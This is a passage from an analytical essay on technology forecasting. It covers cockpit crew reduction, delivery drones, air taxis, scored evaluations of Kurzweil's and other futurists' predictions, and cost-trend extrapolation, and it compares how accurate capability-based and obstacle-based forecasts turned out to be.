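Autoland also has a lower standard to meet than an airliner's autopilot. If the only pilot has collapsed, the alternative is almost certainly a crash, so a system that works nine times in ten would save most of the people on board. The same system would be unacceptable on ordinary airline flights, where the alternative is two healthy pilots.

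### The end of the flight engineer

In the late 1940s, a long-distance airliner often carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the last two unnecessary. The flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems, stayed longer, partly because an American rule required one on any airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds, whatever its equipment. Regulators replaced that rule in the mid-1960s with an assessment of the crew's workload.

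Two-pilot jets entered American service at about that time, but unions resisted them. The Air Line Pilots Association's *Aviation's Safeguard* cites the union's policy as one reason that early Boeing 737s carried a third crew member, although regulators had certified the aircraft for two. In 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the DC-9-80, a larger jet, for two pilots, and the union threatened to strike. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan set up a task force in March 1981 under an agreement that averted a strike.

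In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) unanimously concluded that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80, and potentially the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development. They wrote that a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". The three members came from outside the airlines and the unions, and had 120 days for their work.

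The union argued that a third person gave an extra safety margin when work piled up, helped to spot other aircraft and could step in if a pilot fell ill, though it did not claim that two-pilot jets were unsafe. Manufacturers replied that automation had removed most of the work and that a bored third person was a distraction. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

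Analysts disagreed about what accident statistics showed. Boeing left out accidents it judged unrelated to the crew and found that two-pilot jets were safer. An analyst at Western Airlines repeated the comparison using the official causes of accidents and found the opposite. The task force built its own database and concluded that two-pilot aircraft had at least as good a safety record. By 1980, two-pilot aircraft made up 24% of the American airline fleet and flew 42% of passenger departures. Scheduled airlines had no fatal accidents that year in more than four million passenger flights.

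Two-pilot jets were newer and flew shorter routes than many jets with larger crews, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of crew size. Still, the task force could draw on about fifteen years of ordinary service, and no comparable record exists today for single-pilot airliners.

The Boeing 767 entered service with two pilots in 1982, and the Boeing 757 and Airbus A310 followed in 1983. Permission for two-pilot crews came within a few years of the aircraft, but the flight engineer's job took about thirty years to disappear because older aircraft stayed in service that long and airlines rarely rebuilt their cockpits. FedEx flew its last Boeing 727, which had a three-person cockpit crew, in 2013.

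### Forecasts of one pilot, or none

In August 2017 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save airlines $35 billion a year and said that remotely controlled aircraft could technically be carrying passengers and cargo by 2025. The bank extrapolated that date from technical capability and acknowledged that regulators and passengers might take longer. In its survey of about 8,000 people, 54% said they were unlikely to board a pilotless plane.

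Manufacturers were considering a smaller step, in which one pilot would watch the aircraft alone during cruise. Long flights carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two fly. With only one needed in cruise, two might be enough for some of those flights. In June 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific were working towards such flights on the A350 from 2025. Cathay said it had not committed to being the first airline to operate them.

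In 2020 Airbus finished a test programme in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras, with test pilots on board. Andrea Boiardi, an EASA official, said that the A350, and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X, would suit flying with one pilot in cruise because their safety exceeded the minimum for certification, according to AviTrader. But EASA ruled out flying a whole airline trip with one pilot by 2030, according to Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023).

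In January 2025 EASA delayed its decision from 2027 to 2030 on whether to allow one pilot at the controls during cruise (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Pilots' unions in America and Europe were campaigning against the idea, which they blamed on commercial pressure.

### What the European study found

EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. They surveyed thousands of pilots, reviewed earlier research and ran two simulator experiments, one on sleep and fatigue in an A320 and one on equipment failures in an A350. In their concept, one pilot flies alone for up to 150 minutes while the other rests.

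In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The table shows their main evidence and its limits.

| Problem | Finding | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staying awake alone | 80% of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off | Few crews took part |
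| Waking the resting pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes | Comes from earlier research; the simulator showed no loss of performance |
| Noticing illness | No single instrument detects every kind, while a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average | The 90 seconds comes from a 1971 simulation |
| Catching mistakes | A lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it after the other pilot returned | One case |
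| Using the toilet | Healthy pilots go about every two hours, less than the planned shift | Individuals vary widely |

Some results favoured the manufacturers. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did normally. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, which made the problem easier. Loss of cabin pressure is harder to handle, because people at 35,000 feet can act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time.

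The study's greatest weakness was outside the researchers' control. Manufacturers said their aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with the work but gave no details, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge whether these systems would be good enough. Their conclusion is therefore a poor guide to what Airbus could build, but it does show that nobody had put forward evidence a regulator could act on.

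The study also assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, and found that airlines would then pay for new systems and training but save almost nothing. The savings depend on changing those limits too.

### When the only pilot collapses

A companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), considered using one pilot for the whole flight. It cites American accident records for 1980–1989. On charter and similar flights, investigators recorded 32 cases of pilot incapacitation, which led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in every one the other pilot landed safely. The two kinds of flight differ in other ways, so crew size may not explain the whole difference.

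Estimates of how often pilots become unfit to fly depend on what counts as unfit. One study cited in the report found that airline pilots have about 0.45 medical emergencies per ten million flight hours. Pilots in the report's own survey said they noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 hours, or some 44,000 times as often. The survey figure probably includes tiredness and relies on pilots' memories, but it suggests that a second pilot is useful far more often than accident records show.

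Regulators also judge pilots by their probability of failure. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly in a two-person crew if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. Roughly a tenth of a flight is close enough to the ground for a slow handover to be dangerous, and in simulators the other pilot failed to recover the aircraft about once in a hundred attempts. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of losing the aircraft this way, which matches the limit for a catastrophic equipment failure.

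With one pilot, the automation would have to save the aircraft 999 times in 1,000 to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of the pilot collapsing to a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 successes in a row. The automation would also have to detect the collapse almost instantly during take-off and landing. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would in practice need to be able to fly itself, with the pilot there mainly to make decisions when something unforeseen happens. A single-pilot aircraft would therefore be much closer to a pilotless aircraft than to a two-pilot one.

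EASA now wants new cockpit technology shown to work in ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone uses it to reduce crews. Its rulemaking task once aimed at allowing a single pilot during cruise but is now a plan for "smart cockpits", and EASA's 2026 plan lists that task as on hold as of 31 October 2025. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus projects such as Dragonfly, which tests automatic diversion and landing, may remain at the research stage for some years.

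### Delivery drones

In February 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to integrate civil drones safely into American airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA missed the deadline. Its first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016 and required the operator to keep the drone in sight. Pilots avoid other aircraft partly by looking out of the window, but a drone has no pilot on board to do this. Because there was no reliable substitute, the FAA allowed flights beyond the operator's sight only case by case.

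A delivery company cannot make money if someone must watch every drone. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, which would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds and flying below 400 feet. The FAA had not finalized the rule by the end of that year, more than ten years after Congress's deadline.

Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, showed a delivery drone on American television on 1 December 2013 and said customers might be using the service in four or five years. In December 2016 Amazon delivered a parcel to a customer near Cambridge, England, in a small trial. In June 2019 one of its executives promised deliveries within months. Regular service began in December 2022, in one town in California and one in Texas, and Amazon closed the California site in 2024. By the end of 2025 it was delivering by drone in several American metropolitan areas.

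Other companies and countries moved sooner. Zipline began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016 and passed a million deliveries worldwide in April 2024. In a 2022 study in The Lancet Global Health, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues found that Zipline's drones reached Rwandan hospitals at least 79 minutes faster than road transport, and that about two thirds fewer blood products expired. In April 2019, Australia's regulator approved a drone delivery service in Canberra by Wing, a sister company of Waymo. Meituan has delivered meals by drone in Shenzhen, China, since 2021.

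Rwanda is one of the most densely populated countries in Africa, which made drone delivery harder. But few other aircraft fly low there, and the government was both the customer and the regulator. Zipline also dropped its parcels by parachute at hospitals that expected them, while Amazon had to find a safe spot in a customer's garden. Zipline's deliveries also had a greater benefit, because a patient can die if blood arrives late.

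Safety requirements are also easier for drones to meet than for airliners, because nobody is on board. International guidelines for drones aim at no more than one death on the ground in a million flight hours. If a falling drone would hit anyone within 10 square metres, and it flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, a tenth of them outdoors, each crash has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting someone. The drone may therefore crash once in 1,000 flight hours, whereas an airliner may suffer each type of catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

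### Air taxis

In October 2016 Uber published a plan for electric air taxis that would take off vertically like helicopters but be quieter and cheaper. The plan listed certification, batteries, noise, air traffic control and landing sites among the obstacles. Uber knew of these obstacles when it promised, in April 2017, demonstration flights in Dallas and Dubai in 2020 and a commercial service in 2023. It sold the project to Joby Aviation, a Californian aircraft maker, in December 2020.

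At the end of 2025, no electric air taxi had an American type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design. Joby's target for passenger service had moved from 2024 to 2025 and then to 2026, with Dubai as the likely first city. The German company Volocopter had promised flights during the 2024 Paris Olympics, but it was not certified in time and filed for insolvency that December.

China became the first country to approve an air taxi in October 2023, when its regulator certified the EH216-S, a pilotless two-seater from the Chinese company EHang that staff supervise from the ground. In March 2025 the regulator allowed two operators to sell rides. These were short sightseeing flights around fixed sites, a much smaller operating domain than Uber had planned.

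### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Date | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2012: drones share the airspace | 2015 | General rule for flights within sight, 2016 | +1 |
| The same, including flights beyond sight | 2015 | Rule still a draft at the end of 2025 | At least +11 |
| Bezos, 2013: Amazon delivers by drone | 2017–18 | Trial in England, 2016 | −1 to −2 |
| The same, as a regular service | 2017–18 | California and Texas, 2022 | +4 to +5 |
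| Uber, 2017: commercial air taxis | 2023 | None by the end of 2025 | At least +3 |
| UBS, 2017: remotely controlled passenger aircraft | 2025 | No airliners | At least +1 |
| Airbus and Cathay, 2021: one pilot in cruise | 2025 | European rulemaking on hold | At least +1 |

Ignoring aircraft size could give the UBS forecast an error of zero, because China allowed EHang's aircraft, which has no pilot on board, to carry paying passengers in 2025. The larger error is fairer because UBS was writing about airline costs. EASA's 2023 statement that no airliner would fly with a single pilot by 2030 is a no-earlier-than forecast, and it has held so far.

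Congress's date was an order and Uber's was a target, so neither shows much about forecasting skill. Bezos did give an estimate, and he predicted the capability well, since his company made a delivery within about three years.

### Did certification cause the delay?

Certification alone does not explain the slow progress of delivery drones. Britain let Amazon test drones beyond the operator's sight in 2016, but Amazon did not build a regular service there in the years that followed. Wing won American approval as an air carrier in April 2019, the same month as its Canberra approval, and began deliveries in Virginia that October. American rules therefore allowed a company with a ready drone to start deliveries, though they limited how far it could expand.

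Amazon's drones were also unreliable, which explains much of the company's wait before 2022. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that they had crashed five times in four months at a test site in Oregon. In one of those crashes, in June 2021, a drone fell about 160 feet and started a fire that burned 25 acres. In January 2025 Amazon paused its American drone deliveries for about two months to correct software that could misread the drones' altitude, and that October two of its drones hit the same crane in Arizona.

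The rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight is a better example of delay by the regulator. Companies had been making such flights under individual permissions for years before the FAA proposed a general rule, and the FAA had access to their safety record throughout. Some of the delay was technical, because drones have difficulty detecting small aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The FAA could have required more aircraft to broadcast their position, but private pilots objected to the cost.

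The FAA caused some of the delay to air taxis. In 2022 it changed the legal basis for certifying them, after companies had worked for years on the old one. The next year the transport department's inspector general criticised the FAA for gaps in its rules and poor internal agreement. The FAA finished its rules for training and operation only in October 2024. But the aircraft were not ready either. In February 2022 a Joby prototype with nobody on board crashed during a high-speed test after losing a propeller blade, the kind of failure that the one-in-a-billion limit is meant to exclude. A prototype from the British company Vertical Aerospace crashed in 2023.

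Reduced crews are the clearest case of certification exposing a shortfall in the technology. EASA started with a timetable and a study, and its researchers asked manufacturers what would replace the second pilot's eyes and judgement. Airbus could demonstrate an A350 taking off and landing by itself, but no one had yet demonstrated a system that notices a pilot's illness as well as a colleague does.

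## Large collections of scored technology forecasts

Translation, dictation, household robots, driverless cars and aircraft are well-known cases partly because forecasts about them failed publicly, so a fair test also needs studies that score all the forecasts in a book or database. Assessors have repeatedly evaluated Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, in 2019 and later. Like Moravec, Kurzweil based his forecasts on the price of computing, but he also expected the rate of improvement to increase.

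### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009

In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the book and called 89 of them "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. By October, he had divided the forecasts for 2009 into 147 predictions and marked 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct.

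Stuart Armstrong counted 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results from nine volunteers and from a second group recruited through a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for predictions about 2019. In the table, "right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false".

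| Who scored | Year forecast | Statements | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil and his critics mostly agreed about which devices existed but disagreed about what "common" meant. He predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be "commonly used" by 2009, and he marked this correct because makers of image sensors already stacked circuits this way. John Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, called the chips a niche product. In his review, Kurzweil cites a forecast that one advanced type of three-dimensional chip would make up 6% of the chip market by 2015.

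Kurzweil also marked "Cables are disappearing" as correct, because he had not said they would already be gone. One assessor, whose own office was full of cables, called the statement weakly true, and another pointed to wired mice, printers and displays and called it false. Kurzweil defended his forecast of displays built into eyeglasses by pointing to military and specialist products, since he had written only that people would use them. In both cases he gave himself credit because a product existed, even though his critics expected it to be widely used.

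Kurzweil forecast that a supercomputer would do 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009. The fastest machine that year reached less than a tenth of that speed, and IBM's Sequoia reached it in 2012, a signed error of +3 years. Kurzweil calls such forecasts essentially correct because his critics usually think he is wrong by decades or centuries. Three years is a small error for a ten-year forecast, but it matters for timing products, which is why Kurzweil says he began studying trends.

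The scores also depend on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who had to score this as two statements marked the first false and the second true, so the failed forecast got half marks. Scoring whole passages lowers the score if every part must be right. Armstrong found five of ten randomly chosen passages at least partly true, but a reader who applied that stricter standard accepted only one or two of them.

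Volunteers could also be wrong, for example because they didn't know about a recent product. A companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil* left them to decide what words such as "many" and "most" meant, which partly explains the gap of 12 percentage points between the two groups. Even the lower score is respectable for predictions about life ten years ahead, but both are far below Kurzweil's 86%.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019

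Thirty-four assessors made 3,078 judgements of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. They rated the prediction false in 52% of these judgements and true in 12%, with the rest in between, according to Slashdot. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) told them to ignore how obvious a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

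The next table sorts some of the forecasts by what they were about.

| Kind | Forecast for 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A $4,000 computer matches the human brain | About 50 times short, even in 2025 |
| Hardware | Lattices of carbon nanotubes are a common kind of circuit | Chips are still silicon |
| Hardware | Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | True of most laptops but not of data centres; assessors disagreed widely |
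| Software | Neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution, are in wide use | True of neural networks |
| Software | Glasses show live captions of what people say | Worked by about 2019, though few people had them |
| Everyday use | Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images | Every assessor marked it false |
| Everyday use | Most teaching and meetings take place at a distance | False in 2019, true for a time in 2020 |

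Seven statements out of 105 are too few to calculate a success rate for each kind, but they fit the impression of a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who had scored Kurzweil's earlier forecasts. The commenter thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and did better on software, which is surprising because his whole method started from hardware.

Kurzweil went wrong by assuming that progress would accelerate. For 2009 he had forecast a trillion calculations a second for $1,000, which was about right if the buyer chose a good graphics card. For 2019 he expected 20 million billion for $4,000, or 5,000 times as much per dollar, which would require a doubling about every ten months. He cited a 2009 card that did 0.9 trillion operations a second for about $500. The Nvidia card of 2025 that met Moravec's target did 29 times as many per dollar, so computing per dollar had doubled roughly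 every three years. At that pace, the computer Kurzweil thought would match a brain would cost $4,000 in 1999 money in about 2042. Moravec came closer partly because his estimate of the computing needed to match a brain was 200 times lower.

All five statements that every assessor marked false were about virtual reality or touch at a distance. Some were failures of capability, since nobody could make a "fully convincing" artificial touch. The forecast about teaching and meetings failed because most people preferred to meet in person, even though video calls had worked for years. The pandemic stopped people from doing so in 2020, but the assessors had instructions to ignore that year.

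Some readers think Kurzweil is right about the direction of change and wrong only about its speed. If he is simply ten years early, most of his forecasts for 2019 should come true by 2029. If change takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true by 2039. The price of computing suggests that anything that depends on his hardware forecasts will come later still.

### Other futurists

In 2022 a software engineer graded predictions by the best-known futurists on a Wikipedia list. He judged 7% of a list of Kurzweil's predictions correct, while Armstrong's volunteers had judged 42% of a different list correct. The gap probably reflects both stricter grading and the choice of predictions, since people are more likely to compile a futurist's bold claims than the safe ones. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% for the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, and Patrick Dixon scored 10% for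 *Futurewise* (1998). Several others wrote too vaguely to score.

The grader attributed the errors to a habit of applying one big idea to everything. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy annually and would add more than a year annually within a decade. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kaku expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020. Engineers who worked on chips already knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, but people who looked only at the smooth curve of past performance could not see this.

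For comparison, the grader picked from memory some forecasters with good records, such as Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and Google, who scored 50%. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s also judged well which technologies would matter, though they rarely gave dates. These people knew their subjects in detail, but because the grader picked them for their success, the comparison cannot show how often detailed knowledge produces good forecasts.

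### Forecasts of human-level AI

The 95 dated forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala analysed are harder to score, because most of their dates have not passed. Other AI predictions in their collection have no date. Someone may claim, for instance, that a team could build an AI by scanning a human brain, without saying when anyone will try.

Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly reported in 2012 that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and people have cited this as evidence that AI researchers have no special insight. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Moravec, Brooks and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the kind of person who had made them.

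| Forecaster | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The most optimistic researchers may know more, or people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct or whose forecasts were right. Its only evidence about accuracy is that several groups favoured a horizon of 10 to 25 years, which is distant enough to be plausible but still close enough to be interesting.

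### Which methods and subjects did better

Other studies scored forecasts whose dates had passed. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that judges thought fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field.

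*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of forecasts, including method, subject and source. Only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

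Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. By contrast, nearly every company's forecasts for driverless cars were too early.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, had experts check forecasts that military writers made in the 1990s about 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons or vehicles. Albright's result is consistent with this. Armies can order their own equipment, so a forecast of what they will have in service does not depend on millions of buyers.

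Muehlhauser warned in a 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, that studies scoring old forecasts are weaker than they look. Most old forecasts are too vague to score with confidence, and forecasters rarely said how sure they were. Scorers also can't easily tell how hard each forecast was. An 80% success rate for forecasts about computers may mean that people understood computers well, or that they made safer forecasts about them.

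The Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of this problem by asking for probabilities. In its 2022 tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier contests, answered the same precise questions. The institute's 2025 assessment found that both groups had underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI skill, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters expected a machine to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so the signed errors are −10 and −5 years.

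### Testing cost trends

The strongest evidence for extrapolation comes from prices. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals. For each one, they pretended to stand in some past year, fitted a formula to the data up to then, forecast the later costs and compared them with what happened. They tried six formulas. The two best known are:

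- Moore's law in a general form: cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.
- Wright's law: cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the difference was small because production also tended to grow by a steady percentage each year. When it does, the two formulas give the same forecast.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 for each extra year. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used 53 technologies to derive a formula that explains where the errors come from. In its simplest version:

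typical error = K × √(h + h² ÷ m)

K is the size of the random swings from one year to the next, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The first term under the square root is the effect of these swings accumulating. The second arises because a forecaster never knows the true trend exactly, and a small error in its slope matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

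Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year and K is also 10%. The table shows the typical error, first as the ratio between the forecast and true costs, then as the error in the date when the cost reaches a given level.

| Years ahead | With 25 years of data | With 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 times, or 2.4 years | 1.4 times, or 3.2 years |
| 10 | 1.5 times, or 3.7 years | 1.7 times, or 5.5 years |
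| 20 | 1.8 times, or 6 years | 2.7 times, or 10 years |

Real errors were somewhat larger, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Still, a forecaster can say in advance how wrong the date is likely to be, which few of the companies and futurists could have done. The formula also shows why Kurzweil's price forecast for 2019 was so far off. He had a century of data, but he forecast a rate of improvement that no past decade had sustained.

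Trends also predicted costs better than expert judgement did. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found that formulas fitted to past data beat experts at forecasting the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, although both underestimated progress for almost every technology. The underestimate was most extreme for solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections for 2010–2020. On average, these projected that the cost of solar power would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of more than 6% a year. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

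### From price to use

These tests cover only products that were already on sale, because earlier price records don't exist. They begin after the deployment lag has ended, so they cannot show that a trend predicts how long a new machine will take to reach its first customers. They also favour successful products, since people rarely keep decades of records on failures. Costs do not always fall, and American nuclear power stations became more expensive as the industry gained experience.

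Once a product is selling, its use can follow a trend almost as closely as its price does, and cautious forecasts can be badly wrong. In the 2010s, the International Energy Agency repeatedly published scenarios in which annual solar installations stayed roughly level, while actual installations rose several-fold. Solar is easier to adopt because panels do the same job as the power stations they replace, and buyers can start with one roof.

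Falling prices are a poorer guide when buyers can switch to something else. In 1998 Dixon predicted that homes would have many telephone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. Households instead gave up their second lines as they bought mobile phones and broadband.

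## Which kind of argument came closer, case by case

Large collections of old forecasts rarely record why a forecaster chose a date. The forecasts about translation, speech, robots, cars and aircraft are fewer, but most came with reasons, so a scorer can sort them by argument. The table lists sixteen of these forecasts and the signed error at the milestone each forecaster named. "Company" marks a date someone gave for their own company's product. The automated highway counts as an obstacle argument because its planners started from what a car would need from the road.

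| Forecast | Year | Argument | Date given | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert: translation in important fields | 1954 | Capability | 1957–59 | METEO, one field, 1977 | +18 to +20 |
| Speech survey: accuracy of a human transcriber | 1997 | Capability | 2020 | Microsoft, 2017 | −3 |
| Moravec: $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 1998 | Compute | 2020s | Nvidia card, 2025 | About 0 |
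| Moravec: robots do simple chores | 1999 | Compute | 2010 | Only vacuuming is routine | At least +16 |
| Kurzweil: most text by speech | 1999 | Compute | 2009 | Not yet | At least +17 |
| Fields of Ford: someone's self-driving cars work in defined areas | 2015 | Capability | 2020 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 | 0 |
| Google: self-driving cars for ordinary buyers | 2012 | Company | 2017 | None on sale | At least +9 |
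| Bezos: Amazon delivers by drone | 2013 | Company | 2017–18 | Regular service, 2022 | +4 to +5 |
| Musk: complete autonomy | 2015 | Company | 2017 | Owners must still supervise | At least +9 |
| Bar-Hillel: good translation without people | 1960 | Task too hard | Never | Systems outrank human versions, 2024 | Wrong |
| ALPAC: no useful machine translation in prospect | 1966 | Obstacle | No end date | METEO, 1977 | Held for 11 years |
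| Automated highway open to the public | 1990s | Obstacle | 2020 | Nobody built the lanes | At least +6 |
| Shladover: private cars drive themselves on some motorways | 2016 | Obstacle | By 2026 | None on sale | Above 0, still open |
| Brooks: taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2018 | Obstacle | Not before 2021 | Waymo, October 2020 | Failed by three months |
| Brooks: taxis in ten major US cities | 2018 | Obstacle | Not before 2025 | Waymo, 2026 | Held |
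| Brooks: taxis with a free choice of stops | 2018 | Obstacle | Not before 2032 | Waymo, 2024 | Failed by eight years |

### The count

A dated forecast counts as a hit here if the event came within three years of the date, and a lower bound counts as a hit if the event did not come earlier. Bar-Hillel argued that the task was too hard, so his argument rests on neither capability trends nor deployment obstacles.

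| | Capability, with company dates | Capability, without them | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis with remote assistance count as driverless | 3 of 9 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| They do not count | 2 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Which kind of argument came closer depends on whether a taxi that receives remote assistance counts as driverless. If it doesn't, no company runs a driverless service yet, so all three of Brooks's forecasts hold and Fields's date was at least six years too early. Brooks's stricter reading has some support from Shladover, who wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that Level 4 and Level 5 systems "operate entirely without human assistance". But SAE's definitions allow remote advice, and a passenger gets the same service either way. The looser rule seems fairer, and under it the capability forecasts lead by one hit when the companies' own dates are excluded.

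The capability side leads by only one hit, and other reasonable scoring choices would erase that lead. Brooks's fixed-stop forecast missed by three months, so allowing him the same three-year margin as the other forecasters would tie the two sides at 3 of 6. His kind of forecast is also easier to get right, because a prediction that something won't happen before a certain date stays correct however late it happens.

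Sorting the same forecasts by milestone separates the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones much more clearly. Three of the nine capability and company dates concerned a skill, a price or a service in a few places, and all three were accurate to within three years. The other six concerned everyday use, and all were too early by at least four years. Skill forecasts are not always this accurate. For example, the 2009 speech survey predicted human-level transcription 18 years later than it arrived.

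### Direction of error

Forecasters who stressed obstacles were right that everyday use would come later than others expected. Jameson Wetmore, a technology researcher whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, noticed that in the 1960s, the 1980s and the late 1990s, someone was always predicting driverless cars in 20 years. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay from 1997, admits that one of its authors was too optimistic by almost a factor of two when he predicted in 1960 that useful progress on speech would take 20 years. Despite this, the essay expected everything with electronics, down to toys and watches, to have speech input and output by 2010.

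The cautious forecasters underestimated what machines would be able to do. Bar-Hillel ruled out a kind of machine translator that now exists, and in 2022 superforecasters expected a machine to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years later than one did. Forecasters who emphasized obstacles to deployment also sometimes predicted automation too early, because they expected their proposed solutions to be carried out. Planners thought states would build automated lanes, and Shladover thought carmakers would sell systems for automated motorway driving within ten years.

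Another possible explanation is the common saying that short-term forecasts are too optimistic and long-term ones too pessimistic. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, explains it with a graph in which progress follows an exponential curve and the forecaster draws a straight line that starts above the curve and ends below it. The 1997 speech survey seems at first to fit. Respondents expected dictation in three years, but it took ten, and they expected transcription in 23 years, but it took 20.

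But the survey's near date was for use and its far date was for skill, so it can't separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the milestone. Two other forecasts can. Huang gave Microsoft three years to match human transcribers, and it took less than two, so a short horizon did not make him too optimistic. The automated highway's planners chose 2020 more than twenty years in advance, and that long horizon did not make them too pessimistic. The type of milestone, not the horizon, explains both results, because Huang was forecasting skill and the planners were forecasting use.

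### Usable dates

A planner could have used Moravec's date for hardware and Fields's date for a first limited service. The table's capability and company dates for everyday use would not have helped. Forecasters who stressed obstacles mostly gave no date. ALPAC gave none, and Shladover gave 2075 but did not base it on a trend.

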